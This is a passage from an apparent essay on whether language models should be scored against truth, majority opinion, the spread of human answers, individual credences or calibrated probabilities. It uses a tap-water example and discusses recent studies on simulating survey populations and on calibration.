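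The reply therefore undermines the original argument. If common sense can include falsehoods, it isn't all knowledge, and step 3 fails. Moss keeps the rule that nobody can know what is not so and applies it to credences too. Anyone who defends answer distributions by saying that the community decides what is true can't also rely on Moss's account of knowledge.

The reply also doesn't justify making the distribution of human answers a target for machines. The beliefs a community upholds together are those that nearly all its members accept. When 57% of people agree that "eighty percent of success is showing up", the natural conclusion is that the community has no common sense on the matter, not that its common sense gives the saying a probability of 0.57. When the study treats a model as a whole population, it uses the spread of answers to find out which beliefs are shared. That is a good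 reason to measure the spread, but it doesn't justify having a machine give the minority's answer 43% of the time.

### Five targets

One could score a machine against at least five things, and they differ even in a simple case. A guest asks whether the tap water in a house is safe to drink. Suppose that 30% of similar houses have unsafe water, and that this house is one of that 30%. A hundred people who know nothing special about the house give their opinion. Eighty have a credence of 0.9 that the water is safe, and say yes. The other 20 have a credence of 0.3, and say no.

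| Target | What earns full marks | Purpose it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | "No" | Advice on settled questions |
| The majority view | "Yes" | Picking one reading of an unclear request |
| The answer distribution | "Yes" 80% of the time, "no" 20% | Simulating a population |
| Individuals' credences | 80 people at 0.9, 20 people at 0.3 | Understanding what people assume, and how firmly |
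| A calibrated probability | "It is 0.7 likely to be safe" | Advice under uncertainty |

A test against the truth rewards being right about this particular house, so it counts the answer "probably safe" as a mistake, even though that was a sensible thing to think. Such a test also can't be applied to many commonsense questions. For example, Cheng and colleagues ask what tool someone uses to put cheese on a pizza, but the question isn't about a particular pizza, so there is no fact about whether the tool was a spoon.

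Scoring against the majority view works for such questions because it rewards the answer that most people would take for granted. When somebody says to put the water on the burner to boil, most people would agree that a machine should assume the water is in a kettle or a pot. But this scoring also rewards popular mistakes, and it doesn't show the machine that a fifth of people distrust tap water.

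#### The answer distribution

Someone who wants to try out a survey before paying for one, or to simulate a crowd, needs the 20 people who say no as well as the 80 who say yes. Some of them are wrong, but a simulation of people should include their mistakes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) measures whether prompting a model with a language or a country brings its answers closer to those of the matching people in a large international survey. It takes no position on whether a close match is always good, which seems right for a measure of this kind.

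Even here, a good score can mislead. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to answer for people in 66 countries and regions. They compared the percentages each model stated when asked how a group would answer with the probabilities that governed the model's own choice of answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88, and the models' own answer probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80. But for 37% of the questions, on average, the two distributions had different top answers. A model may therefore score well on its stated percentages but not reproduce them when it answers the questions directly.

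Liu and colleagues also found that when one model wasn't told to answer for any country, its answers matched Mongolia's second best out of the 66 places, though it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and models' stated percentages tend to be more even than people's answers. A model that spreads its percentages evenly because it lacks information will therefore look well informed about any evenly divided population.

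Liu and colleagues suggest mixing the two distributions so that the top answer is usually the one the model would give, while the shape stays close to the stated percentages. Across six models and three opinion surveys, this raised agreement on the top answer from 72% to 96%. It also raised the average distance from people's answers, measured as the share of answers that would have to change, from 29% to 34%. That trade-off is reasonable for a simulation, but the method would be of little use to the guest, who wants to know about the water.

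Training a model to be a good assistant may make it a worse simulator of people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that optimising a model for the responses people prefer makes it cover less of the range of human behaviour than weighting the same responses equally. People may prefer a clear, polite answer to the one they would have given themselves.

#### Individuals' credences

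Kamath and colleagues score a machine against each person's credence, which preserves the difference between doubt and disagreement that a count of answers loses. This method suits a machine that has to understand what people leave unsaid, because a speaker who is 0.99 sure that her listener knows something will leave it out, while one who is 0.6 sure may explain it.

Kamath and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to rate each inference 30 times. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but rarely gave ratings near the middle. In that middle range, a new group of people produced much the same typical ratings as the original group. The models' repeated ratings also varied far less than the ratings of different people.

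The models' lack of variety counts less against them than their shortage of middling ratings. A careful person who rated the same inference 30 times would also give nearly the same number each time, so the lack of variety shows only that one model is a poor stand-in for a crowd. The shortage of middling ratings looks more like overconfidence. But nobody checked how often crops perish in a drought, so we can't tell whether the people's ratings were more accurate.

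People's credences are also easy to change. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions, sometimes after reading arguments written by a language model. Arguments for an answer raised its average rating, and arguments against it lowered it. Although it can be reasonable to change one's mind in response to a good argument, this means that the target machines are scored against depends on what people have just read. People who ask machines for advice will increasingly have read arguments written by machines.

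#### Calibrated probabilities

The machine would serve the guest best by saying that the water is 0.7 likely to be safe, unless it can find out about this particular house. Höltgen (2024) explains in *Practical foundations for probability* that calibrated predictions are useful for decisions because they let one work out in advance how well a policy will do over a set of cases. Suppose warning a guest causes 1 unit of trouble, and letting a guest drink unsafe water causes 4. In 1,000 houses like this one, warning every guest causes 1,000 units. Never warning causes 1,200, which is 4 for each of the 300 houses with unsafe water, so the machine should warn.

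If the machine had instead used the share of people who said no, 20%, as the probability that the water is unsafe, it would have calculated a loss of only 4 × 200, or 800 units, from giving no warning. It would then have given no warning, and the loss over the 1,000 houses would have been 200 units greater than if it had warned everyone.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, warn that researchers often use the same number for two things, a machine's confidence that it is right and the share of people who would choose an answer. If a machine gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each, it may mean that people are evenly divided or that nobody should trust its answer. The two readings also call for different tests. Suppose 60% of people say yes to each of 100 questions, and yes is correct for 90 of them, as can happen when many people are slightly better than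 chance. A machine that matches the shares should give "yes" 0.6 every time, but a calibrated one should give it 0.9. Cheng and colleagues write that their test shows whether a machine captures common sense "in a calibrated way", but they measure how well it matches the shares.

Baan and colleagues would use a model's probabilities to represent how people's answers vary, and separate methods to estimate whether the model is right. This seems sensible, since a machine may need both numbers. For example, it might tell the guest that most people think the water is safe but that the risk is higher than they think.

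A drawback of calibration as a target is that somebody has to find out what happened, and nobody records why every pan of water is on the stove. A machine could also be calibrated by giving every house the same credence of 0.7, so a good test must also reward telling safe houses from unsafe ones. Where records are missing, people's credences can help. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* describes a way to pool them that estimates how expert and how well calibrated each person is. In two experiments this method did better than the mean or the median, and it can work without knowing any of the right answers. But it treats people's opinions as evidence about the world and corrects them where necessary, while a score for matching those opinions does not.

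### A better case for answer distributions

The best argument for measuring the spread of people's answers is about understanding what people say, not about knowledge. People leave things out when they speak because they expect listeners to fill them in, and different speakers leave out different things. A machine that always assumes the most common reason for boiling water will misunderstand everyone who has another reason. It will repeatedly misunderstand people without clean water, because they are in the minority every time. How often people have each reason is an ordinary fact about them, which a machine can get right or wrong, and the share of people who give each answer is evidence of it.

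Human answers are better evidence for some questions than others. Suppose that in real kitchens 50% of pans of water are boiled for tea, 30% for cooking and 20% for killing germs. If each of 100 people thinks of one occasion at random and says what the water was for, the shares will usually be within about ten percentage points of these figures. The group's answers then contain information that no single member has, as in Mozer and colleagues' simulation. But if everyone names the most common purpose, the shares will be 100%, 0% and 0%. And if people think first of whatever is vivid or recent, the shares will be wrong, and asking more people won't correct them. One could check this for a few questions by counting what people do, for instance with kitchen diaries, and comparing the counts with the answers.

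The people who answer also have to include the people the machine will serve. If a machine is meant for a place without clean tap water, scoring it against the American shares that Cheng and colleagues collected could be worse than having no shares, because a low divergence from them would be mistaken for success.

This argument supports testing whether a machine *knows* how people's answers are distributed. It requires the machine's own answers to match that distribution only when the machine is simulating people. One can test the knowledge by asking for percentages, but Liu and colleagues' results show that one must then check whether the machine uses them. For example, water for killing germs has to keep boiling for about a minute, while water for tea can come off the stove as soon as it boils. A household robot that knows one pan in five is for killing germs can ask before it turns off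 the heat, without having to say one time in five that the water isn't for tea.
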